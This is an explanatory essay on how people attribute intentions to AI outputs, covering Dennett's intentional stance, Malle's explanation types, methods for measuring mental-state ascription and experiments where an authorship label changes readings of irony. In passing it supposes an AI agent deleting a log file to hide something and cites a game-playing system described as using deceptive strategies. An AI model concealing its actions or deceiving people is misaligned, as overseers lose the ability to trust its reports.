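# How people ascribe intentions to AI outputs, and how stated origin changes their judgement

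## What does it mean to say that an AI system meant its output?

People often judge whether an AI system meant what it wrote or did. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I ate fried chicken all day," and the chatbot answers, "You ate so healthily." The reply might be irony, if the chatbot has registered that fried chicken is unhealthy and expects the user to hear the praise as a tease. It might be an error, if the chatbot misread the message or holds false information about fried chicken. Or it might be politeness, if the chatbot registered that the meal was unhealthy and offered a kind word anyway. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, used a Chinese version of this exchange in an experiment and let readers choose among these three interpretations and "others".

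The words alone do not settle the choice. The same reply would be ordinary praise after "I ate salad all day". After fried chicken, a reader can see that the reply does not fit, but not why. If a friend had said it, the listener could consider tone of voice, what the friend knows about food and whether the friend likes to tease. With a chatbot, the reader has only the text and whatever they have been told about where it came from.

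A reader who decides that an AI system's output is ironic has made an ascription of intention, which is a person's judgement that a system meant what it said or did. That judgement may be true or false. Evidence about what people ascribe to a system is often poor evidence about what is true of the system, and vice versa.

### Three ways to predict what a system will do

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three strategies for predicting behaviour, with a chess-playing computer as his main example. One of these, the physical stance, uses an object's physical state and the laws of nature. For example, we can predict that a computer standing in flood water will not work. In principle, we could also predict a chess move by tracing electrical energy through the machine, but nobody could do this in practice.

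Someone taking the design stance predicts a thing's behaviour from what its builders made it to do, assuming that each part works as designed. A typist knows that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin without knowing what metal it is made of. A person who knew a chess program exactly could follow its instructions to work out the next move. But Dennett thought in 1971 that the best chess computers had already become too complex for their own designers to predict this way.

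The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the computer's opponent treats it as a rational agent and asks what move would be best, given its goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules) and its information about the board. Dennett argued that it is then a small step to call the information beliefs and the goals desires. He admitted that such predictions are precarious, since they fail whenever the opponent is wrong about the goals or the computer's design doesn't produce the best move, but he considered them the only manageable ones.

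All three stances can be applied to the chicken reply. An engineer might look for a hardware fault. A developer might say that the system produces encouragement whenever a user mentions a meal. A user might suppose that the chatbot believes something about fried chicken and wants something from the conversation.

A reader who says a chatbot "must have misread the message" denies that it was joking but still credits it with a belief, a false one. Dennett observed that we treat people the same way. When a prediction about a person fails, we first revise what we suppose the person knows (he must not have heard, he must not know English) and only later doubt that he is rational. Rao and colleagues use "intentional stance" more narrowly than Dennett does. They take a choice of "irony" as the sign that a reader has adopted the stance, and a choice of "misunderstanding" as a verdict of unintended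 error. On Dennett's usage, both readers may well have adopted it, and they disagree only about what the chatbot believed and wanted.

Taking the intentional stance does not commit anyone to a claim about what the system is like inside. Dennett's definition says only that one can explain and predict the chess computer's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and the predictions are the same if one speaks of "belief-analogues" instead. He called the choice of stance pragmatic, and he thought that one person could, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, give the example of a viewer who watches Donald Duck chase the chipmunks that are after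 his pancakes. The viewer understands that Donald is angry without believing that he exists.

A user who says that a chatbot "was teasing me" may be treating it as if it had intentions only because that makes the conversation easier to follow. Even when this approach works well, it doesn't prove that the intentions are real. In their literature review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) ask for independent theoretical and empirical support before anyone claims that a system has intentions.

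Dennett wrote that we treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of what they are made of, whether they are conscious and where they came from. If readers of AI text took the same approach, learning a text's origin would matter to them only so far as it improved their predictions. Whether they do is an empirical question.

### What people may be ascribing

Philosophers also use "intentionality" in a technical sense, for the property of being about something. A belief about fried chicken has this property, even though having the belief doesn't require intending anything. Dennett capitalized the word to keep the two senses apart, and Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) similarly warn readers not to confuse them in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. Freire and colleagues discuss the philosopher Grindrod's argument that a language model's words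 are about the world in the technical sense, because the model produces them through a mapping between its internal states and things outside it. They reply that even if he is right, it remains open whether the model does any of this intentionally.

When people ask whether a chatbot meant its reply, they are using "meant" in its everyday sense. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of social science research on explanation, defines an intention as a mental state in which a person commits to carrying out an action or achieving an aim. Under this definition, people can ascribe a commitment to an action or to an aim, and language gives them a third thing to ascribe.

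A communicative intention is a speaker's aim that the audience recognise what he or she means by the words. Irony depends on that recognition, so the joke fails if the user takes the praise at face value and feels pleased about the chicken.

An intention to act is a commitment to the action itself, in this case producing that particular sentence. An intention to bring about an outcome concerns the action's purpose, which for the chatbot's reply might be to get the user to eat a salad tomorrow or to keep the user chatting. Miller's survey makes the same distinction between an action and its effects, and between a near-term ("proximal") intention and the more distant one it serves.

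In ordinary life, a person can have one of these intentions without another. An actor who speaks a line on stage intends to speak it but is not telling the audience anything on his own account. A flatterer wants an outcome, the listener's goodwill, and needs the listener not to recognise that the compliment is meant to win it. When an AI agent acts rather than talks, the question of what it meant to communicate may not arise. If an agent deletes a log file while tidying a folder, a reviewer can ask whether it intended to delete that file and, separately, whether it did so to hide something.

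People seem to have fairly demanding criteria for calling an action intentional. The psychologist Bertram Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people to rate described behaviours and to define the relevant words. On their account, which Thellman and colleagues summarise, people see a behaviour as intentional only when they see a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention to perform the action, the skill to perform it, and awareness of performing it. A reader could therefore grant that the chatbot had a goal of amusing the user and information that mock praise amuses people, and still refuse to say that it teased the user intentionally. The reader may think the reply fit the chicken by luck, or doubt that a chatbot is aware of anything.

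Philosophers disagree about whether language models actually have communicative intentions, though readers interpret chatbot replies without settling the question. Writing about GPT-3, an early large language model, Montemayor argued that models do not have them, because they lack communicative goals or motivations and cannot take part in a conversation with a shared purpose. Attah replied that a model may have them in a weak sense, which requires only some freedom within a system of choices. Freire and colleagues, who report the exchange, doubt that a rich space of possible outputs is enough for communicative intention. Their doubt seems fair, since a deck of cards can also be shuffled into a very large number of orders. But Montemayor's conditions are hard to test from outside, and systems have changed a great deal since GPT-3.

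### Reasons, causal histories and plain causes

Much of what people believe about a system's intentions shows in how they explain what it did. Miller relies on Malle's account of everyday explanation, in which people first sort behaviour into intentional and unintentional. They explain unintentional behaviour by citing causes, but they have several ways to explain intentional behaviour. The most important distinction among these is between giving an agent's reasons and giving the history behind those reasons.

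Knobe and Malle illustrate the difference between reason explanations and causal-history explanations with a mother, Jessie, who punishes her son. If we say she did it because he broke the window, we give a reason explanation, which explains an action by the agent's own beliefs and desires. Jessie might have had this thought herself. If we say, "Because she is a tyrant," we give a causal-history explanation, which explains an action by what lay behind the agent's reasons, such as upbringing or, for a model, training. Jessie would never have reasoned that she should punish her son because she is a tyrant, but her character helps explain why she saw a broken window as a reason to punish him.

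Applied to the chicken reply, Malle's types look like this:

- A reason explanation: the chatbot wanted to tease the user and expected the user to get the joke.
- A causal-history explanation: the chatbot's developers had trained it on conversations full of banter, and that is why it wanted to tease.
- A plain cause: a software fault dropped the word "fried" and put "salad" in place of "chicken" before the message reached the model.

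Malle also includes enabling factors, which explain how an intentional action succeeded. An example would be that the chatbot was skilled enough at sarcasm to get the wording right.

"Because of its training" can belong to more than one of these types. A speaker may mean that training gave the chatbot its reasons, which still treats the output as intentional. Or they may mean that training was a plain cause, producing the words directly without the chatbot having any reason for them. Many speakers probably have not decided which they mean.

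Jacovi and colleagues show how to distinguish the types in a machine. They imagine a self-driving car that does 50 km/h in a 20 km/h zone because debris on its camera made it misread the sign. The car then hits a bump that it could not detect, leaves the road and strikes a wall. In a simplified version of Malle's scheme, the car's representation of the limit as 50 takes the place of a person's belief. The debris belongs to the causal history of that representation, since with a clean camera the car would have represented the sign differently. The bump is an external cause. Without it, the car would still have misread the sign but would not have crashed. This test, which asks what would change if one factor were different, is much easier to apply to an invented car than to a chatbot, because nobody can tell from one sentence what the chatbot represented about the user's lunch.

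A causal-history explanation can make an agent look less rational and less in control, and Miller's survey explains why. A reason explanation presents the action as the agent saw it, and presents the agent as acting on grounds. A causal-history explanation need not do either, and may cite motives of which the agent is unaware. Jessie may have had a reason for the punishment, but someone who hears only that she is a tyrant learns nothing that would make it sensible. To that listener, the punishment seems to come from a trait that she did not choose and may not notice.

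Miller also reports a consistent finding from O'Laughlin and Malle's study of groups. When participants were asked why all the people in a department store had come there, they tended to cite background facts, such as a sale that day. When asked the same about a group of friends, they tended to say that the friends wanted to spend the day shopping together. Miller tentatively suggests that people cite causal history when they cannot find a shared intention to ascribe. People can always cite a causal history for an AI system's output, since some training lies behind it. But Jacovi and colleagues warn that listeners may fill in a missing part of an explanation wrongly. A reader told only about training may conclude that the chatbot had no aim at all, or may imagine a motive that nobody mentioned.

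### What an audience hears about origin

Stated provenance is what an audience is told about an output's origin. It comes in three kinds. An authorship label identifies the text as written by a person or a machine. A statement of training history describes the data, examples and rewards that shaped the model's behaviour. A statement about the source of the goal identifies who set the goal that the output served, which could be the user, the developer, the business that runs the chatbot, or the model itself.

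Any of these statements may be false or incomplete, and people can respond to a false one just as they would to a true one. Experimenters can use this by keeping a text fixed and changing only what they say about it, as Rao and colleagues did when they attributed the same replies to an AI companion or to a human.

Different kinds of stated origin also give a reader different information. Told "A person wrote this," the reader can draw on what they know about how people joke. From "The developers trained it on banter," the reader learns how the system came to reply as it did. From "The company told it to tease customers," the reader learns what outcome was wanted and that someone other than the system wanted it. The reader might then judge the reply fully deliberate but attribute the intention to the company.

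To weigh a claim about training history, a reader needs a rough idea of how developers make a language model. In pretraining, they run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations in the style they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or an automatic scorer rate them, and the training procedure makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A system prompt is text that the developer or the business operating the model places ahead of the user's message. It steers the replies in that conversation but isn't training, because it doesn't change the parameters.

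Several things could lead a chatbot to say "You ate so healthily." The model might have picked up sarcasm from ordinary web text in pretraining. Its developers might have fine-tuned it on jokes; Rao and colleagues note that developers increasingly train such systems to use humour and irony to build rapport. Raters might have rewarded praise so consistently that the model praises any meal, without irony. Or a system prompt might have asked for a teasing manner. A reader who learns that raters rewarded praise has good grounds to stop reading the remark as ironic, and one who learns that the model was fine-tuned on jokes has some grounds to read it that way. But neither reader knows yet whether the chatbot was aiming to be understood.

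## How is the ascription of intention measured, and how readily do people make it?

Researchers cannot observe a judgement about intention directly, so they infer it from what people do, such as ticking a number on a questionnaire, moving a slider towards one description or writing an answer to "why?". Most of the methods come from research on robots. Results vary widely. In one experiment, people rated a robot's actions as just as intentional as a person's, while respondents to a large survey rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain no higher than a rock's. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers asked people to do.

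### Rating a behaviour as intentional

The simplest method is to describe a behaviour and ask how intentional it was. Thellman and colleagues gave 90 Swedish-speaking university students a questionnaire about a character called Ellis, who does eight things in a kitchen. Four are desirable, such as mopping the floor, and four are undesirable, such as burning a cake or lying about having cooked the dinner. The accompanying pictures showed Ellis as a woman to 47 students and as a humanoid robot to the other 43. The students rated each behaviour on a seven-point scale, from "not at all" to "completely", for how intentional it was, how far Ellis controlled it and how desirable it was.

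The average intentionality rating was 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot. Students thought the woman had slightly more control (4.61 against 4.08). They also rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were for each behaviour, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the woman and the robot in about four-fifths of the comparisons.

Although the overall averages were equal, students rated the good behaviours as more intentional in the woman than in the robot (5.40 against 5.00). For the bad behaviours, Thellman and colleagues report in their results that three of the four seemed less intentional in the robot, but in their discussion that three of the four seemed more so. The averages fit the discussion, because the robot must have scored higher on the bad behaviours (about 3.3 against 2.9) for the overall averages to be equal. Students also rated a conscious goal as a somewhat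 more likely cause of the burnt cake when the robot had burnt it, though they thought it unlikely in both cases. The difference across all four bad behaviours was not statistically significant, so this is at most weak evidence that people more readily see a robot's mishap as deliberate.

Thellman and colleagues also report very high agreement among the students about which behaviours were intentional, at 0.97 for the robot and 0.99 for the woman out of a maximum of 1, and they infer that the students were confident in their interpretations. But these figures measure the reliability of ratings averaged over more than 40 people, which can be very high even when individuals disagree a good deal. The standard conversion to a single rater gives roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for the robot and 0.6 to 0.8 for the woman, so individual students disagreed considerably more about the robot.

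A bigger problem is that some of the descriptions already implied that Ellis had intentions or feelings. Lying is intentional, so a student who accepted that "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner" had little left to decide about intention. Two other descriptions stated that Ellis was happy or frustrated. The students may also have understood the question differently for the two agents. The questionnaire did not define "intentional", and for a robot the word could easily mean "what it was programmed to do". Thellman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but start by assuming that it did not happen.

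Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in their critical review of the methods, *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, add that ratings of pictures and written scenarios show what people think about a behaviour in the abstract. Someone dealing with the robot might react differently. They are also sceptical of a more direct method used by Terada and colleagues, who let people interact briefly with a remote-controlled chair and then asked which of Dennett's stances they had taken. To answer, participants need to understand Dennett's terms and observe their own thinking accurately, which people are notoriously bad at.

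Other researchers infer the ascription of intention from people's behaviour instead of asking them about it. Yamaji and colleagues built mobile rubbish bins that moved towards litter and made twisting and bowing movements. Children often responded by putting the litter in the bins, and the researchers concluded that the children had ascribed an intention to them. Schellen and Wykowska warn that other variables can influence such indirect measures. A child might only have worked out what the bin was for, which would be the design stance.

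### Choosing between a mental and a mechanical description

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) directly compared the intentional stance with the design stance. Their InStance test consists of 34 short picture stories, each made of three photographs of iCub, a humanoid research robot. Below the photographs is a slider with a sentence at each end, one explaining the robot's behaviour mechanically and the other explaining it by a mental state. In an example that Schellen and Wykowska reproduce, iCub receives three coins and looks at them, either "because iCub thinks it deserves more" or "because iCub is counting".

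Participants move the slider towards the sentence they find more plausible. It runs from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental) and starts at 50. A person's score is the average over all 34 stories, so a higher score means they found the mental descriptions more plausible overall.

The 106 Italian speakers who took the test scored 40.73 on average, which suggests a mild preference for mechanical explanations overall, but few individual answers were near the middle of the scale. On most stories, responses varied about as much as they would if everyone had chosen one end or the other. Marchesi and colleagues confirmed this pattern among the 89 participants who had no experience with robots, of whom 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it.

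Marchesi and colleagues tested whether people sometimes adopt the intentional stance by checking whether the overall average differed from 0. It did, but this is a weak test. The slider cannot go below 0, so any carelessness or hesitation raises the average, and a person answering at random would score about 50. Two patterns in the answers are better evidence. People who leaned towards the mental description on some stories tended to do so on others (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.83). The averages for individual stories also ranged from 10 to 78, although the robot and its facial expression stayed the same.

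Stories seem to score higher when they show a person with the robot. Nine of the 34 stories averaged above 50, and eight of those nine included a person. The published scores average about 50 for the 13 stories with a person and about 35 for the rest. Marchesi and colleagues looked for such an effect by statistically grouping stories that people answered alike, but did not find one.

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the stories from the original test to a larger sample of 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that worked best together. These fell into two groups, with an average score of 50.78 for stories in which the robot iCub interacts with a human and 30.62 for those in which it is alone. People who scored high on one group tended to score high on the other (a correlation of 0.55), so the test seems to measure both a personal tendency and an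 effect of the situation. The effect of interaction may be relevant to chatbots, which are nearly always in an exchange with someone, but the test used photographs of a robot and its results may not apply to text.

Spatola and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that people choose the mental description merely because it takes less effort. They expected people who enjoy effortful thinking to prefer the mechanical sentences, because it takes work to override the habit of explaining things in human terms. Instead, people who reported enjoying such thinking leaned slightly more towards the mental descriptions (correlations of 0.22 and 0.26 for the two groups of stories).

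The test may create the stance it is supposed to detect, because it offers participants a mental explanation that they might not have thought of themselves. It also measures only which of two sentences a person prefers, so a clumsy mechanical sentence raises the score as much as a convincing mental one. Someone who finds both sentences silly can only leave the slider near the middle, and gets the same score as someone who finds both equally good. Participants also cannot attribute the intention to someone else, for example by saying that the robot's programmers wanted it to look at the coins.

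Some of the mechanical sentences are not very mechanical, either. We would normally call counting coins a mental activity, and a person who chooses "counting" may well think that iCub knows how many coins there are. Before running the test, Marchesi and colleagues asked 14 people with philosophy degrees to rate the sentences without the pictures, from 0 (totally mechanical) to 10 (totally mental). The mental sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale. The researchers then changed 15 of the 35 pairs they had at that stage.

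There is also no human score to compare with the 40.73. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human actor, but descriptions such as "calibration of motors" sound absurd when applied to a person. Participants found the task very strange and began to see the actor as robotic. Researchers can therefore use the test to rank people or stories, but not to find out whether people treat a robot as less intentional than a human.

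### Letting people explain in their own words

Researchers can avoid suggesting answers to participants by asking them why a robot did something and then classifying their replies. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf describe three levels of classification, taken from Malle. The first is the mode of explanation, such as a reason or a plain cause. The second is the type within that mode, for instance whether a reason is a belief or a desire. The third is linguistic form, including whether the speaker marks a mental state with a word such as "thinks" or "wants".

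The third level matters because people often ascribe a belief without naming one. Suppose one person says that a robot went to the kitchen "because it thought the cup was there" and another says "because the cup was there". A count of mental verbs like "thought" would miss the second answer. But the cup's location can explain a deliberate trip only if the robot had registered it, so a coder may classify both answers as reasons. The measure is the proportion of explanations in each class, which researchers can compare between robots and humans.

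De Graaf and Malle analysed people's explanations of robot behaviour in this way in 2019. Thellman and de Graaf cite that study, along with the kitchen experiment, as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots with the same concepts they use for humans. This supports the forced-choice results, because it suggests that people produce mental explanations of robots even when nobody offers them one. Coding free explanations also adds a source of error, since the coder has to decide what the speaker meant. For example, the answer "because it was programmed to fetch cups" is as ambiguous as "because of its training".

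### Rating what a system is capable of

Surveys about language models mostly ask instead what kind of mind the system has, without mentioning any particular action. In an influential survey, Gray and colleagues had people rate 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, on a range of mental capacities. The researchers found two dimensions in these ratings. Agency covers planning and acting, while experience covers sensations and feelings.

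Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, used these two dimensions in a survey of 975 people in the United States. Each participant saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 entities, drawn at random from 14 AI systems and 12 other things. They rated each entity from 0 to 100 on four questions. Two were about agency, asking whether it can "make plans and work towards goals" and whether it can exercise self-control. The other two were about experience, asking whether it can feel pain and whether it can feel pleasure. Only the agency questions bear on intention, and the one about plans and goals comes closest to measuring it.

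All the AI systems scored higher on agency than a rock (4) and far lower than an adult human (94). Their agency scores ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. ChatGPT scored somewhat lower than Cicero and about the same as the two other chatbots. The AI systems' experience scores ranged from 5 for a robot vacuum cleaner to 17 for Jennie, and ChatGPT's score did not differ significantly from that of a rock or a hard drive.

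Of the AI systems, people thus ascribed the most feeling and the least planning to the puppy. So we can learn little about whether people think a chatbot has aims by asking whether they think it is conscious or has feelings. This applies to several surveys that Ladak and colleagues summarise. Anthis and colleagues found that 10% of people in a nationally representative US survey believed ChatGPT was sentient, which the researchers defined as being able to have positive and negative experiences. Scott and colleagues showed people short videos of GPT-3, the voice assistant Alexa and a robot vacuum cleaner, and found that viewers ascribed some degree of consciousness to each.

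Jacobs and colleagues measured agency and experience separately for ChatGPT, and people rated it higher on agency. Both ratings rose after participants saw three short prompts with ChatGPT's replies, which suggests that people do not hold these views very firmly. Descriptions may also affect ratings, and may explain some of the difference in agency between Cicero and ChatGPT in Ladak and colleagues' survey. Participants had just read that Cicero can "negotiate, cooperate, and use deceptive strategies", whereas the description of ChatGPT mentioned conversation and answering questions. The survey appeared in April 2025, so its participants were judging older systems than today's.

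The low ratings for agency need not contradict the kitchen experiment, in which students judged the robot's and the woman's actions equally intentional. Someone can think that a robot meant to mop the floor and also that it is a poor planner. The students were judging actions within a story, where a robot that mops the floor is obviously doing it on purpose. The survey respondents rated how much planning and self-control a machine is capable of, on a scale that also had to fit adult humans.

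We therefore can't predict from a capacity rating how a person will interpret a particular output. A user who rates ChatGPT at 30 out of 100 for planning may still read "You ate so healthily" as a tease, and one who rates it at 80 may think it misread the message. As Ladak and colleagues describe them, none of these surveys included a question about whether the system meant a specific reply. Rao and colleagues came much closer to measuring whether people ascribe communicative intention when they had readers choose between irony and misunderstanding.

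### Do people believe what they ascribe?

All these methods record what people say, and people say many things about machines that they don't mean literally. Marchesi and colleagues give the example of someone who gets a wrong answer from a phone's voice assistant and asks it, "why are you so stupid?" Like Dennett, they accept that participants may only be treating the robot as if it had mental states, without taking a position on whether it does.

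However, it is hard to say what an ascription without any such commitment would be. Suppose a user says that the chatbot "thinks fried chicken is healthy". If she believes that the chatbot thinks this, she believes that it has a thought about chicken. She can say the sentence non-literally, but it is not clear how she could believe it non-literally. If she doesn't believe it, she seems only to have used a convenient phrase, without ascribing a thought to the chatbot.

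In the second case, she may instead think that the program is in some computational state that links chicken with praise, and use "thinks" as shorthand for it. She may be playing along with a fiction, as a parent does when a child says her doll is hungry. Or she may have no opinion about the chatbot's mind and find that talking this way helps her predict what it will say next. A user in any of these positions could give the same rating on a slider as someone who literally believes that the chatbot has thoughts.

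A follower of Dennett can reply that ascribing a belief isn't the same as believing that it exists. A chess player can defend her queen on the assumption that the computer wants it, without believing that assumption, much as a mathematician can assume a premise to see what follows from it. The follower could go further and claim that if treating the computer as wanting the queen reliably predicts its moves, there is no further question about whether it "really" wants the queen.

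The first reply explains well what it is to take the intentional stance. But an ascription of intention is a judgement, and a player who merely assumes that the computer wants her queen has taken the stance without making one. An InStance score is therefore better evidence that someone has taken the stance than that they have ascribed an intention. The bolder claim would remove this difference, but only for people who accept a disputed theory of what beliefs and desires are, and we can't assume that participants do.

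Schellen and Wykowska hope that future tests will rely less on self-report and use measures such as reaction times or brain activity. Researchers can also test whether an ascription changes how people treat the machine. Thellman and de Graaf report an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a human trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot. The human moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while Pepper was looking away. Nineteen percent of participants explained Pepper's behaviour by a belief about being deceived. This is a second-order belief, a belief about somebody's mental state, and Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots don't really form such beliefs.

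The participants who ascribed this belief were also less willing to accept unfair offers from Pepper in a task about dividing resources. This suggests that the ascription was more than a figure of speech. It does not prove that they literally believed it, since someone who only assumed that Pepper knew about the trick might bargain in the same way. Because the participants arrived at the ascription themselves, those who made it may also have been warier people to begin with.

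## Does being told that a machine wrote the words change what readers take them to mean?

Researchers test whether the stated author changes what readers take words to mean by giving everyone the same words and varying only the authorship label. If two groups read "You ate so healthily" after the same remark about fried chicken and interpret it differently, the wording can't explain the difference. Psychologists were using this design on people long before ChatGPT, and it works equally well with an automated judge as the reader.

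A label also brings to mind what readers already believe about that kind of author, such as how often they make mistakes and how much thought they put in. So if readers respond differently to the same text under two labels, the stated author matters, but researchers need more evidence to show that this is because readers see less intention.

### Poets and a random program

In 1991, Gibbs, Kushner and Mills published three experiments that used short comparisons. Some were metaphors ("A family album is like a museum"), some were literal ("An art gallery is like a museum") and some made no obvious sense ("A tortoise shell is like an art gallery"). They told participants either that famous twentieth-century poets had written the comparisons or that a computer program had assembled them at random from a list of words.

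In the first experiment, participants rated both the metaphors and the literal comparisons as more meaningful when they believed that poets had written them. In the second, participants decided as quickly as they could whether each comparison was meaningful. They were faster to accept metaphors attributed to poets, and slower to reject nonsensical comparisons attributed to poets. In the third, participants wrote down what each comparison might mean, and came up with more interpretations when they believed that a poet had written it.

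A bias in how people answer could also explain these reaction times. Someone who expects poets to make sense may lean towards answering "meaningful" before the sentence appears. She will then accept metaphors quickly and reject nonsense slowly, even if she understands the sentences no faster than she otherwise would. Average reaction times can't distinguish this bias from a real change in how fast people understand the sentences.

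*Impact of Context Information on Metaphor Elaboration* (2018) reports a conceptual replication designed to separate the effects of prior bias and easier processing. It used the diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In this model, a person choosing between two answers, here "meaningful" and "not meaningful", accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches the boundary for one of them. A prior bias moves the starting point closer to one boundary, while easier processing raises the drift rate (v), the average speed at which evidence accumulates.

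A head start and a higher drift rate both make "meaningful" responses faster on average, but a head start clearly shortens even the fastest responses, while a higher drift rate mainly shortens the slow ones. The researchers fitted the model and found that the stated author had changed the speed of processing and not the prior settings.

The main claim from 1991, that people make sense of a metaphor more readily when they believe a poet wrote it, therefore still holds. But the labels "famous poet" and "random program" differ in more than intention. Famous poets are good at metaphors, so readers can expect some reward for their effort. A random program's output isn't supposed to mean anything, so a reader who believes the label has a good reason to stop looking for a meaning. A language model's words depend on the conversation that precedes them, and people who know this might treat them quite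 differently from random output.

### The same reply from a person or an AI companion

The irony experiment by Rao and colleagues is a closer match for chatbots, because neither of its stated authors was famous or random. The researchers told 30 participants that they would read short dialogues between two people, and the other 29 that the dialogues were between a person and an AI companion. All the dialogues came from the same script. The researchers described the AI as a system built in their own laboratory so that participants would not rely on their opinions of a commercial model such as GPT-4.

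Each of the 80 replies had two possible lead-ins, one that made it ironic and one that made it literal. For example, "You ate so healthily" followed either a day of fried chicken or a day of salad. Each participant saw 40 replies with the ironic lead-in and the other 40 with the literal one, mixed with 80 neutral exchanges. The irony was clear to a separate group of 20 people, who had rated the ironic versions 6.59 out of 7 for irony on average and the literal versions 1.59.

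After the reading session, participants went back and judged whether each reply's literal meaning fitted the remark before it. If it didn't, they chose an explanation. The table shows the number of replies in each of the three named categories, and the shares exclude the category "others".

| Interpretation | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 634 (56%) | 842 (75%) |
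| Misunderstanding | 455 (40%) | 177 (16%) |
| Politeness | 40 (4%) | 102 (9%) |

Irony was the most common interpretation under both labels, but participants chose "misunderstanding" about two and a half times as often for the AI as for the person. A polite speaker, like an ironic one, creates the mismatch deliberately. Together, irony and politeness made up 84% of interpretations for the person and 60% for the AI.

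When participants classed a reply as ironic, they judged its motive (friendly humour or sarcasm) similarly whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. Rao and colleagues suggest that the label affects whether people infer an intention at all, but that once they have inferred one, they interpret it as they would another person's.

They call the resulting stance "partial" because it falls between two outcomes they had described. Under a full intentional stance, participants would have chosen irony equally often for both speakers. With no intentional stance, "misunderstanding" would have been the most common choice for the AI. But a group result of 56% could arise because every participant half-believes that the AI can joke, because some fully believe it while others reject it, or because all of them think it can joke but decide case by case whether it did.

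Readers may also think that an AI can be ironic but expect it to misunderstand more often than a person does. In the pooled counts, readers favoured irony over misunderstanding by about 4.8 to 1 for the person and 1.4 to 1 for the AI. By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the odds readers would give before seeing the particular reply, multiplied by how much better the reply fits irony than misunderstanding. Because the replies were identical, readers could produce the whole difference without doubting that the AI means its jokes, if they thought the ratio of errors to jokes was about 3.4 times as high for AI companions as for people. This would still change what they ascribe to a particular reply, but it wouldn't show that they regard the AI as a lesser sort of speaker.

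Another possible cause is the order of the tasks. The AI group rated AI on scales such as "artificial" to "genuine" and "performed" to "heartfelt" before reading any dialogues. The other group did so afterwards, so that the questions would not make them suspect that their human speaker was a machine. As a result, only the AI group had just been thinking about whether an AI can be sincere when they began the dialogues. Rao and colleagues themselves suggest that participants may have found some of the scripted replies unnatural, and felt free to call them mistakes when the speaker was an AI but not when it was a person.

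The sample was also small and young (aged 18 to 35), and the researchers did not preregister their hypotheses and analysis (commit to them publicly in advance). Even so, a gap this large in a simple classification task is hard to attribute to chance, though its cause is less certain.

According to Rao and colleagues, a 2013 study by Utsumi, Watanabe and Wakayama found no such gap. People in that study rated irony from a computer as about as ironic, and about as intentional, as irony from a human. It seems odd that people would see more intention in irony from a much more primitive machine. Rao and colleagues' explanation is that people applied human social habits to simple computers without thinking, or treated the computer as an extension of its programmer, whereas a more humanlike system prompts them to consider whether it really has a mind.

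Nass and colleagues found what may be a similar unthinking habit. People evaluated a computer more favourably when it asked for the evaluation itself than when a different computer or a paper questionnaire did. Presumably few of them thought they could hurt the computer's feelings. But the two irony studies also differed in language, in the kind of irony and in design, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. The most important difference may be the question participants were asked. A participant who rates how ironic a remark is may never consider that the speaker made a mistake, whereas Rao and colleagues offered "misunderstanding" as an answer. With so many differences between them, the two experiments can't show that people have become more sceptical of machines.

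### What the brain recordings add

While participants read the dialogues, Rao and colleagues recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures small changes in voltage at the scalp. The response to a single word is hard to distinguish from other brain activity, so researchers average over many trials. This average, called an event-related potential, shows the typical change in voltage after a particular kind of event, in this case the appearance of the adjective that made the reply ironic or literal, such as "healthy".

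Researchers name the peaks in this signal by their direction and approximate timing, so the P200 is a positive peak about 200 milliseconds after the word appears. For each peak, Rao and colleagues compared the response to a word in its ironic setting with the response to the same word in its literal setting. The difference, or irony effect, was smaller for the AI at two of the three peaks:

- The P200 is associated with noticing early on that a word doesn't fit. Its irony effect was 0.50 microvolts for the person and 0.21 for the AI.
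- The P300 is associated with surprise at something rare, and only a quarter of the dialogues were ironic. Its irony effect was similar for both.
- The P600 is associated with rejecting the literal meaning and working out what the speaker meant instead. Its irony effect was 0.62 microvolts for the person and 0.35 for the AI.

The similar P300 suggests that the AI group was not just paying less attention. Participants did the classification task only after reading the dialogues, so the recordings suggest that the label affected them while they were reading, not only when they chose an answer.

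The recordings are weaker evidence about intention, because the P600 also appears when people read ungrammatical sentences. In another experiment by Rao, Wu and Cai, participants who believed that a language model rather than a person had written the sentences showed a larger P600 for grammatical errors and a smaller N400, a negative peak associated with fitting a word's meaning into its context, for errors of meaning. The researchers' explanation was that people expect a language model to get its grammar right and its facts wrong. The same expectation could explain the smaller P200 in the irony experiment, since a remark that makes no sense is less surprising from a source that often gets things wrong.

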